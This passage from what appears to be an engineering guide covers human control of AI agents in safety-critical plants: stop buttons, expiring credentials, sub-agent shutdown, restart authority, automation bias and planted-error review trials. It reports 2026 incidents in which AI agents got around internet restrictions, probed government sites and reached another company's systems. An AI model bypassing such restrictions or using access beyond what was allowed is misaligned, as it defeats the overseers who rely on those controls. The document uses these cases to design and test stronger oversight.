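Operators hesitate to stop a process if they expect restarting it to take hours of work. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state from which it can resume, reduces that work. Macedo recommends keeping the plan and the record of decisions on disk, since a model retains no memory between runs. In the purest design Macedo describes, the agent starts every turn with a fresh context and reads everything it needs from files, so stopping it between turns loses almost nothing.

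For the reactor, the checkpoint should also list the actions completed, those still pending and the approvals in force. Restoring the checkpoint doesn't return the plant to its earlier condition, because somebody may have moved a valve by hand while the agent was stopped, and the reactor's contents will have changed temperature. A resumed agent must read the equipment's present condition before it proposes anything, and software should cancel any approval that depended on the earlier condition.

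A stop can arrive after the agent has sent a command but before the controller has confirmed it, so the log should record the intention first and the confirmation afterwards. If the log holds only the intention, it doesn't show whether the controller carried out the command. Repeating "Set the feed valve to 30%" is safe in that case, because doing it twice gives the same position. Repeating "Open the feed valve by a further 10%" opens the valve too far if the first attempt worked. Where engineers can't avoid commands like this, they can give each one a unique number and have the controller ignore any number it has already seen.

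Only some actions can be undone. Software can return a valve to its earlier position, but it can't take a chemical back out of the mixture. Even when an action can be undone, doing so may be wrong if conditions have changed. For example, the earlier cooling flow may no longer suit a reactor that has become hotter. Engineers should mark each permitted action in advance as reversible, reversible within a stated time, or irreversible.

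An agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it send commands, can be set to expire after 30 seconds unless a separate program renews them. An agent that misses a renewal then loses access within 30 seconds, even if an attempt to cancel its credentials fails. If credentials last all day, the plant depends on someone successfully cancelling them. The agent must not be able to renew its own credentials. With such short expiry times, even a brief fault in the renewal program cuts off every agent, so the fallback must be able to handle that too.

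Each command should carry an expiry time and a condition, such as "only while the reactor is below 70°C", and the controller should reject the command if the time has passed or the condition isn't met. Otherwise, a network delay can hold "reduce cooling to 40%" in a queue until after the operator has stopped the agent and opened the valve. The clocks on both machines have to agree, or the controller may accept an expired command. Stopping the agent should also empty the queue.

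Finally, an agent may start sub-agents and give them parts of its task, and stopping the main agent doesn't necessarily stop them. The software should give every sub-agent an ID that belongs to the parent's job and refuse credentials to any agent without one, so that one stop reaches all of them. Control Room applies a stop to all the models and engines that a job uses under its ID. Designers also have to choose how many agents each stop button covers. A single button that stops every agent on the site is easy to find, but it may disable an agent that is safely handling a different emergency.

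### The time budget

A human stop works only if all its steps fit within the process safety time, the time from fault to harm:

detection + understanding + decision + action + equipment response < process safety time

In the invented reactor, the agent cuts the cooling by mistake, and the contents will burst a seal 120 seconds later.

| Step | What happens | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
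| Detection | The temperature rises far enough to set off an alarm | 20 | 20 |
| Understanding | The operator works out that the agent has cut the cooling | 45 | 65 |
| Decision | She chooses to shut the reactor down | 15 | 80 |
| Action | She reaches the button and presses it | 5 | 85 |
| Equipment response | The valves move and the cooling takes effect | 20 | 105 |

The total is 105 seconds, which leaves a margin of 15 seconds, but the times for understanding and decision are estimates for one person on an ordinary day. Detection, action and equipment take 45 seconds, so the operator has 75 seconds to understand the situation and decide. If the time she needs is normally distributed with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, she will take longer than 75 seconds in about 23% of cases. Only timed stop drills with the plant's own operators can show whether these assumptions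 are right.

Guidance on alarms and process safety is even more cautious. In alarm management, about one alarm every ten minutes is considered an acceptable average load for an operator, and a real fault may set off several in the same minute. In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers count the independent safeguards against an accident. They commonly credit an operator's response only if she has at least ten minutes, a clear signal and a simple action to take, and even then they assume that she fails about one time in ten. Under this rule, they would give no credit for a human response that must happen within 120 seconds.

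The reactor therefore needs an automatic trip, a conventional protective system that brings it to the safe state without human action. If the trip's logic takes one second, the sequence takes 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 seconds. This also satisfies a common rule of thumb that a protective function should finish within half the process safety time, which is 60 seconds in this case. The trip needs its own sensor and valves so that a fault in the agent or the ordinary controller can't disable it.

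With the trip in place, the reactor starts moving to its safe state while the operator is still reading the alarm. She can press the button earlier if she notices a problem before the alarm sounds. Otherwise, her job is to confirm that the trip has worked, keep the agent from intervening, and look after the plant as it cools.

Designers who want a person to decide first must give that person more time. An alarm triggered by the agent's command, rather than by the resulting temperature rise, might cut detection from 20 seconds to 2 and raise the margin to 33 seconds, still far short of ten minutes. Limiting how fast or how far the agent may close the valve can help more, because the reactor then heats more slowly, which lengthens the process safety time.

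The operator's button must also act directly on the equipment. Waiting up to 35 seconds for a central AI system to confirm a stop would increase the total time from 105 seconds to as much as 140.

The same calculation gives a very different result for OpenAI's research jobs, where the stop takes only about 1% of the total response time. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to judge it. Adding 35 seconds for the stop gives just over an hour. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but faster detection and judgement would save far more time. The whole process would be too slow for a reactor with two minutes to spare.

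### Who may stop, and who may restart

Anyone who sees a danger should be able to stop the process without asking permission, including the operator, a technician beside the reactor and an engineer reading the agent's log. The automatic monitors should also be able to stop it. A junior technician who has to phone a supervisor first loses some of the time available to stop the process safely.

Operators must also face no penalty for stopping a process, even when the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose a needless stop wastes £20,000 of product and an accident would cost £10 million, not counting injuries. Stopping then saves money on average whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.2%. An operator who expects a reprimand for each false alarm will wait until an accident seems much more likely than that. Managers can penalise stops without intending to, for example by publishing each shift's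 lost production.

OpenAI's rule for its research jobs rightly puts the burden of proof on the teams on call. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job. Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that the pause would be automatic. Staff need to know whether the job will pause automatically or they must pause it themselves.

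On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the expected automatic stop never came, leaving people unsure whether the run was meant to stop. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. When an automatic stop fails to trigger, people can easily assume that no stop is needed. The written rule should therefore make a failed automatic stop a sufficient reason to stop the process by hand.

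Far fewer people should be able to restart the process than to stop it. Resetting the stop, restarting the equipment and restoring the AI's access are separate decisions, and a plant may run for weeks under its conventional controller before anyone restores that access. Under normal machine-safety practice, a reset works only when all the safety functions are operating, and it does not start the equipment by itself. The operator can reset the stop once she has checked the reactor, and her supervisor can approve restarting the equipment.

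The engineer responsible for the process and somebody who understands the AI system should decide together whether the agent returns to service. They should first know what caused the stop, test the fix, and check that no old command, credential or sub-agent remains. Control Design, describing the US machinery standard NFPA 79, mentions that a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state. An agent that lost its access in an emergency should likewise start from a known state rather than from the middle of its last task. No agent should be able to restore its own access or another agent's, and a production manager who is losing money every hour shouldn't make the decision alone.

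### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has had to apply several of these rules. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped using its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly. It examined every other job individually before letting it resume, and some needed changes first. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

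OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. A plant could restart in the same order, beginning with a limited function under stricter control and leaving the most powerful function until last.

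After the September incident, OpenAI also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to a few hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September. OpenAI would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had made further attempts to break through its defences. It decided never to resume training the model involved.

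Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. The company repaired these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. If it had closed only the original gap, it would have restarted with the other weaknesses still there. Similarly, a plant that has traced a stop to one bad command should look for other commands that could do the same harm.

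These pauses covered particular kinds of work, and OpenAI kept releasing products, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases. An engineering firm should define the scope of a pause just as precisely, because "we have paused the AI" could mean one reactor's agent or every agent on the site.

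OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them, and outside checking was incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. For a reactor, someone independent of both the production team and the AI team should see the evidence before the agent gets its access back.

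## Keeping expert reviewers alert, skilled and independent

Review points and stop buttons protect people only if the person using them is paying attention and knows the work well enough to judge it. Even a fully qualified engineer can lose either that attention or that knowledge, often as a result of working with the automation.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described how automating a process plant or a cockpit can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She then spends most of her time watching and has to act only when something unusual has gone wrong.

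Monitoring a process doesn't keep an operator in practice at controlling it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. That skill fades without use, so someone who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again when she has to take over. She will also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get that feel.

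Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. People also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Engineering firms that use generative AI are in a similar position. A graduate who has only ever approved AI-drafted stress calculations has much less to judge them by than a senior engineer who has done hundreds herself.

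Even skilled people have limited attention. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick a box marked "I have reviewed this artefact" without paying attention to the artefact.

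The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that it is deciding correctly. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in real time, so she can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. A reviewer of AI-drafted engineering work usually has more time than a plant operator, and today she may well know more than the model about her own discipline. As models improve, her position will come to resemble the operator's.

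Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on two related failures that affected experts as well as novices. Complacency is poor monitoring of automation that usually works, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias makes people follow wrong advice and miss problems that the machine didn't flag, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

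Most research on automation bias predates generative AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Since a project can't recruit engineers who are immune to the bias, these three factors are useful because it can change them.

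### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine reported many faults with cryptic messages, some of them just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't explain the codes. Serious faults suspended the treatment and required a complete reset. Others only paused it, and the operator could resume by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times. Pauses were routine, and most had nothing to do with the patient's safety. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. In training,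 she had also heard about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down after five seconds with the message "H-tilt" and a display reading "no dose". The operator pressed "P" four times, with the same result each time, and the machine then suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. A technician from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200. She died of her cancer that November. According to the autopsy, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation damage if she had lived.

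The operator pressed the key so readily out of habit, but a more alert operator would also have had little reason to stop, because pressing "P" was standard procedure and the display indicated that the patient had received no dose. The older Therac-20 had related software faults but injured nobody, because it had independent hardware interlocks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

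In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make a dose-rate malfunction suspend the treatment, so that nobody could continue with a single press of the "proceed" key. AECL reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. The request was still outstanding when the Therac-25 overdosed two patients in Tyler, Texas, the following spring.

A change made for convenience weakened another check. The software compared the settings on the machine with those the operator typed at the console, and allowed treatment only if they matched. Operators complained that typing took too long, so AECL let them copy the values with the return key. The software still ran the comparison, but it was now checking the settings against a copy of themselves. An AI tool that fills in a reviewer's checklist would weaken her review in the same way.

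Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, drew on the Therac-25 in Military Times in March 2026 to argue that a human whose sole function is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. He is right when the approver has only the machine's own account to go on. But his argument goes too far when the approver is an engineer who can open the source documents, run her own calculation and refuse without penalty, and who has the time to do so.

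### What developers do with AI-made code

The best recent data on how people review generative AI output come from software development, and none of the studies below examined safety-critical work. Most of the code in them can be changed after release, and mistakes in it rarely injure anyone. Engineers in regulated industries may review more carefully, but their attention has the same limits.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or modified files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warned that so many requests lead to approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

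A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

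These figures probably exaggerate how badly an engineer would do on her own project. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace the prompts with the classifier. The decline during a session is more informative, because the setting was the same throughout.

The experiment also shows that a tired human adds little to an automatic check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to notice as well.

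Users do examine some requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and they arrive less often. But people may then treat an approved plan as proof of what the agent did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. When reviewing finished work, participants relied heavily on the plan and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted.

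Some developers were far stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when making integration decisions. Others found that they understood AI-written code only superficially because they hadn't written it, and that they had to review everything again after each correction. The seventeen interviews show the shortcuts capable people use when proper review takes too long, but not how common these habits are.

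### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests, along with logs of who used AI tools and when.

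Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
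| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review seems not to have grown with demand. The total number of pull requests tripled, and the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

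This did not visibly lower quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden decline, but these measures miss defects not yet found. The company also let developers choose when and how much to use AI, so the study can't determine exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Its more conservative estimate is that adopting and using the tools multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

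Studies of open-source projects suggest that the review of AI-assisted code depends as much on who submits it as on the use of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a human with AI were closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster than core members' work. An engineering firm would want to give the most scrutiny to work from people who know the system least.

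### The arithmetic of a review load

Suppose an engineering team's AI tools produce 40 artefacts a day and a proper review of each takes 15 minutes. The work needs 10 hours, which is more than one engineer has. Suppose also that 2% of the artefacts are defective and that she catches 70% of the defects. The number she accepts by mistake in 20 working days is

40 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.70) × 20 = 4.8

About five defective artefacts therefore pass her review each month, even if she works 10 hours a day without tiring. She rejects a defective artefact about once every two days and approves roughly 70 others in between, so she learns to expect the next one to be sound.

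The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that defects are spread evenly. The figures are invented, including the 50% catch rate for a hurried review.

| Arrangement | Review hours a day | Defective artefacts accepted in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, 15 minutes each | 10 | 4.8 |
| One engineer, 9 minutes each, catching 50% | 6 | 8.0 |
| Deterministic gate for 20 artefacts, engineer reviews the rest for 15 minutes each | 5 | 2.4, plus any that pass the gate |
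| Two engineers who review separately, 15 minutes each | 20 | 1.4 |

If a manager keeps the target and the working day unchanged, the engineer has to hurry her reviews, and the records look the same as if she had reviewed carefully. If she takes 15 minutes over each artefact and stops after six hours, she reviews 24 of the day's 40. The backlog then grows by 16 a day and reaches 320 after 20 days, which at least makes the shortage of review capacity visible.

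The result for two engineers depends on each missing different defects. If both start by reading the same AI-written summary, the second may catch only 30% of what the first missed. Then 3.4 defective artefacts get through instead of 1.4, for the same 20 hours of review a day.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues compiled a long list of remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction, but their position paper reports no trial of the list as a whole. Remedies can also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures, design and automation, the discipline's own standard solutions.

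**Recording a judgement first.** Experiments in other fields support having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice on a nutrition task, one of which required them to decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction may choose a design that is less effective at preventing over-reliance.

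Time is the larger problem in engineering. Ten minutes of independent thought on each of 40 artefacts a day would add nearly seven hours of work. Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A full independent judgement is worth the time for a few artefacts, such as a hazard list. For routine calculations, the engineer could spend a minute writing down the range she expects and the load case she thinks will govern.

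Anthropic's classifier offers some support for withholding the AI's arguments, though only indirectly, because the classifier is a model and not an engineer. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When those messages and the tools' output were included, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

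**Fewer and better-placed approvals.** Anthropic's data come closest to a large-scale test of letting software decide what it can and refer only the rest to a person. Its classifier mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which removes most interruptions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic states that the system doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

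This remedy also recreates Bainbridge's first irony. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user has to start making decisions again when the agent is already having trouble and she has been doing something else. A project should give the engineer a short briefing at that point and pause the process until she has read it.

**Breaks and rotation.** Testers did worse as Anthropic's sessions went on, which, like the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display, is a reason to keep reviewers' turns short. Rest alone achieves little, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Nobody has established how long turns should be for reviewing AI-made engineering work.

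Rotation also means that each incoming operator needs time to understand what the plant is doing. If this takes 20 minutes and turns last two hours, operators spend a sixth of each turn catching up, and the outgoing operator should stay until the new one has caught up. Rotation is easier to organise for artefact review because engineers can change over between artefacts. Alternating between reviewing AI drafts and doing the same kind of work unaided gives engineers a break from approving drafts and keeps their skills in use.

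**Practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that wasn't practical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. They also need general strategies for faults that nobody has predicted, so practice on known faults isn't enough.

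Recent evidence from medicine suggests that experts can lose skill after they start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may partly explain the decline. It didn't test whether regular practice would have prevented the fall.

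Half a day of unaided work every two weeks takes 5% of an engineer's working time. She should do complete tasks, such as a hazard analysis from a blank page, and get a colleague's comments, because practice without feedback can reinforce mistakes. New engineers need much more unaided work because they are still learning skills that experienced engineers only need to maintain.

**Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary.** The person who accepts the work shouldn't gain from its acceptance. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The software company's goal of doubling merged pull requests is such a target, because a reviewer who delays a change lowers the company's measure of success. The study doesn't show that this pressure caused the silent approvals, and no experiment has measured how separation affects the review of AI-made work. The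 case for separation rests on safety engineering's long practice of independent verification.

Separation requires a second qualified person who knows the project less well and will take longer to review each artefact. A small firm may have to hire one from outside. It should use the outside reviewer for irreversible steps and the most severe hazards, and the reviewer should not report to the manager whose deadline is at stake.

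Telling reviewers about automation bias is the simplest remedy and probably the weakest, given what Parasuraman and Manzey found about instructions. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that there is a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. It also warns that reviewers may overcorrect and reject too much. In safety-critical work, that is usually better than accepting too much, but it still causes problems. If the engineer in the earlier example wrongly rejected 10% of the good artefacts, she would send back about four good ones a day while catching one defective one every other day, and her colleagues would soon try to avoid her reviews.

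### Will people adapt, or better tools suffice?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, since people learned how far to trust search engines and may learn the same about AI agents. The objection is partly fair, because much of the evidence that LLMs weaken thinking consists of self-reports and early findings. One example is a study of brain activity in people writing essays, which is weak evidence about stress engineers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for users to evaluate, whereas an agent prompts them to authorise actions when a plan is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.

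People often adapt to a system by finding ways to save effort. The Therac-25's operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed after frequent harmless pauses. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Users' judgement improves only if they find out when they were wrong. Somebody who trusts a bad search result often discovers the mistake within minutes, while an engineer who approves an undersized bracket may not find out for years, if ever. Adaptation is therefore least reliable for rare, delayed failures, which are the ones safety reviewers most need to catch.

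The case for better tools is stronger. In Anthropic's experiment, software caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. Where an automatic check has proved better than human review at catching the errors that matter, also requiring human approval mostly uses up reviewers' attention. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and include automatic checks among their remedies, but they object that tools can't correct a mismatch between the reviewer's competence and the task, or exhaustion from long sessions.

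Anthropic's result also doesn't extend to every type of error. A classifier can learn to block a command that deletes a database because the command is recognisable from its text. A hazard missing from a list leaves no text to recognise, so someone who knows the plant still has to judge whether the list is complete.

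## Testing human control and presenting the evidence to an assessor

A signature on an artefact shows who accepted it, but not whether that person would have noticed a fault. An assessor, the independent specialist who judges whether a project's safety evidence is good enough, needs to see how reviewers performed when an artefact was faulty. Real faults are too rare to provide much of this evidence, so the project has to run trials with deliberate faults.

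| Measure | Definition | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted faults that reviewers identify | Faults that are too obvious or too frequent |
| False rejection rate | Share of sound artefacts that reviewers reject | A test set with few difficult but sound artefacts |
| Time to understand | Time from the alarm until the operator correctly states what is wrong | Operators who know which fault is coming |
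| Stop delay | Time from the start of the fault until the equipment is in its safe state | A clock that stops when somebody presses the button |
| False stops | Share of harmless events in which the operator stops the process | Operators who are reluctant to stop at all |
| Takeover time | Time from losing the AI until manual work is within normal limits | Volunteers who have just practised |

### Planting errors in realistic artefacts

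In a planted-error trial, someone outside the review team puts a known fault into a sound artefact and returns it to the usual review queue. A detection counts only if the reviewer names the fault. For example, a reviewer who rejects a pump calculation for its poor layout has not detected the wrong mass planted in it. The queue must also contain sound artefacts, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%.

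The faults should resemble the ones the project's AI makes, such as a real figure from the wrong cell of a data sheet, a withdrawn drawing or a change nobody requested. Some should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information. The trial tested AI systems, not people, and nobody knows how closely its errors match those in real papers, but the result fits the earlier point that a missing hazard leaves no text to notice.

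A single overall detection rate can hide reviewers' weakness at finding omissions. Suppose reviewers find 27 of 30 planted faults: all 24 wrong values but only three of the six omissions. The overall rate is 90%, but the rate for omissions is 50%, and with only six cases the true rate for omissions could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

Planted faults should also be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who meet a fault in every second artefact soon start looking for the next. If 2% of artefacts are normally defective, planting 30 faults at that rate takes 1,500 artefacts, or more than seven weeks of work for a team that receives 40 a day. A trial that runs continuously within normal work is therefore better than an annual test day.

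The trial creates its own hazard, since a reviewer may approve a planted fault. The organiser should keep a list of the altered files' content hashes, and the release software should block any file whose hash is on the list. As soon as the reviewer has decided, the organiser tells her about the fault and restores the original file.

Reviewers in a trial should have only their usual time. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts against companies' financial statements, with a limit on how many lines it could look up. It reviewed 25 defective drafts at each limit and caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, but a trial that gives reviewers an hour for an artefact they normally check in nine minutes will probably exaggerate their detection rate.

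### What 27 out of 30 proves

Finding 27 of 30 planted errors gives an observed detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 73% to 98%. The lower limit is the true rate at which reviewers would find 27 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which they would find 27 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The engineering team in the earlier example receives 16 defective artefacts in 20 working days. At a detection rate of 98%, it accepts about one every three months, and at 73%, it accepts more than four a month. An assessor should therefore ask whether the process is still safe at the lower end of the interval. Finding 90 of 100 planted errors would raise the lower end to 82%.

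The calculation assumes that the 30 trials are independent. If three engineers each review ten faults, one engineer's misunderstanding of vibration may account for all three misses. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number each engineer reviews, and ρ measures how similar each engineer's results are to one another, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With n = 30, m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 30 trials give about as much information as 11 independent ones. If the engineers find ten of 11 faults, the interval for the detection rate is about 59% to nearly 100%. Having more engineers review fewer faults each gives better evidence for the same total work. Engineers shouldn't discuss the faults during the trial, and the organiser shouldn't reuse a fault that they have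 already heard about.

### Stop drills

A stop drill presents the operator with a fault and measures how long the equipment takes to reach its safe state. The plant should run it unannounced, because an operator who expects a drill will be watching the screen. Some drills should take place at night, during a busy shift or with the main connection to the agent cut.

Safety limits how realistic a drill can be, because nobody should overheat a working reactor to test the staff. On a simulator, operators can face the whole emergency, and the instructor can freeze the screen and ask what has happened to measure how long they take to understand it. On the live plant, a drill can cut off the agent while the conventional controller keeps the temperature steady. The plant can test the complete path from button to valves during a planned shutdown. Somebody who knows about the drill must be able to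 cancel it if a real fault occurs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms for AI agents that range from slowing and pausing to isolation and full termination. It also makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. Drills should therefore cover each kind of stop the plant relies on, and the observer should check the valves as well as the agent's status.

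Suppose a slow leak of cooling water leaves the operator 20 minutes before harm occurs, and the plant requires her to reach the safe state within 10. A drill fails if she takes longer than 10 minutes. By the zero-error formula used earlier for statistical gates, 59 drills without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%, at 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At the same confidence, 29 drills without a failure would be enough to support the conventional assumption that an operator fails one time in ten.

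The same 59 drills also give a limit for the stop delay. If the slowest stop took eight minutes, the plant can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such stops take no longer than eight minutes. The average delay would be less useful, because an accident is most likely when a stop is slow.

One failure in 59 drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5% to 7.8%. Supporting a 5% limit would then take 93 drills in total, with no further failures. A manager can't discard the failed drill on the grounds that the operator was new, since new operators also work night shifts. The drills must also be independent. Pressing one button 59 times in an afternoon tests the wiring but provides little evidence about the operators. At one drill a week, 59 drills take more than a year, and a material change to the agent or the control screen during that time weakens the evidence from earlier drills.

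Some drills should present an alarm with a harmless cause, so the plant can count false stops. A low count isn't necessarily good, because operators may avoid stopping a process that is slow to restart. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes a separate intervention button that briefly interrupts the automation and then lets either the person or the system resume. That would suit an operator who mildly doubts the agent, but it would be unsuitable in a dangerous situation, where the system mustn't resume by itself.

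### Handover to manual work

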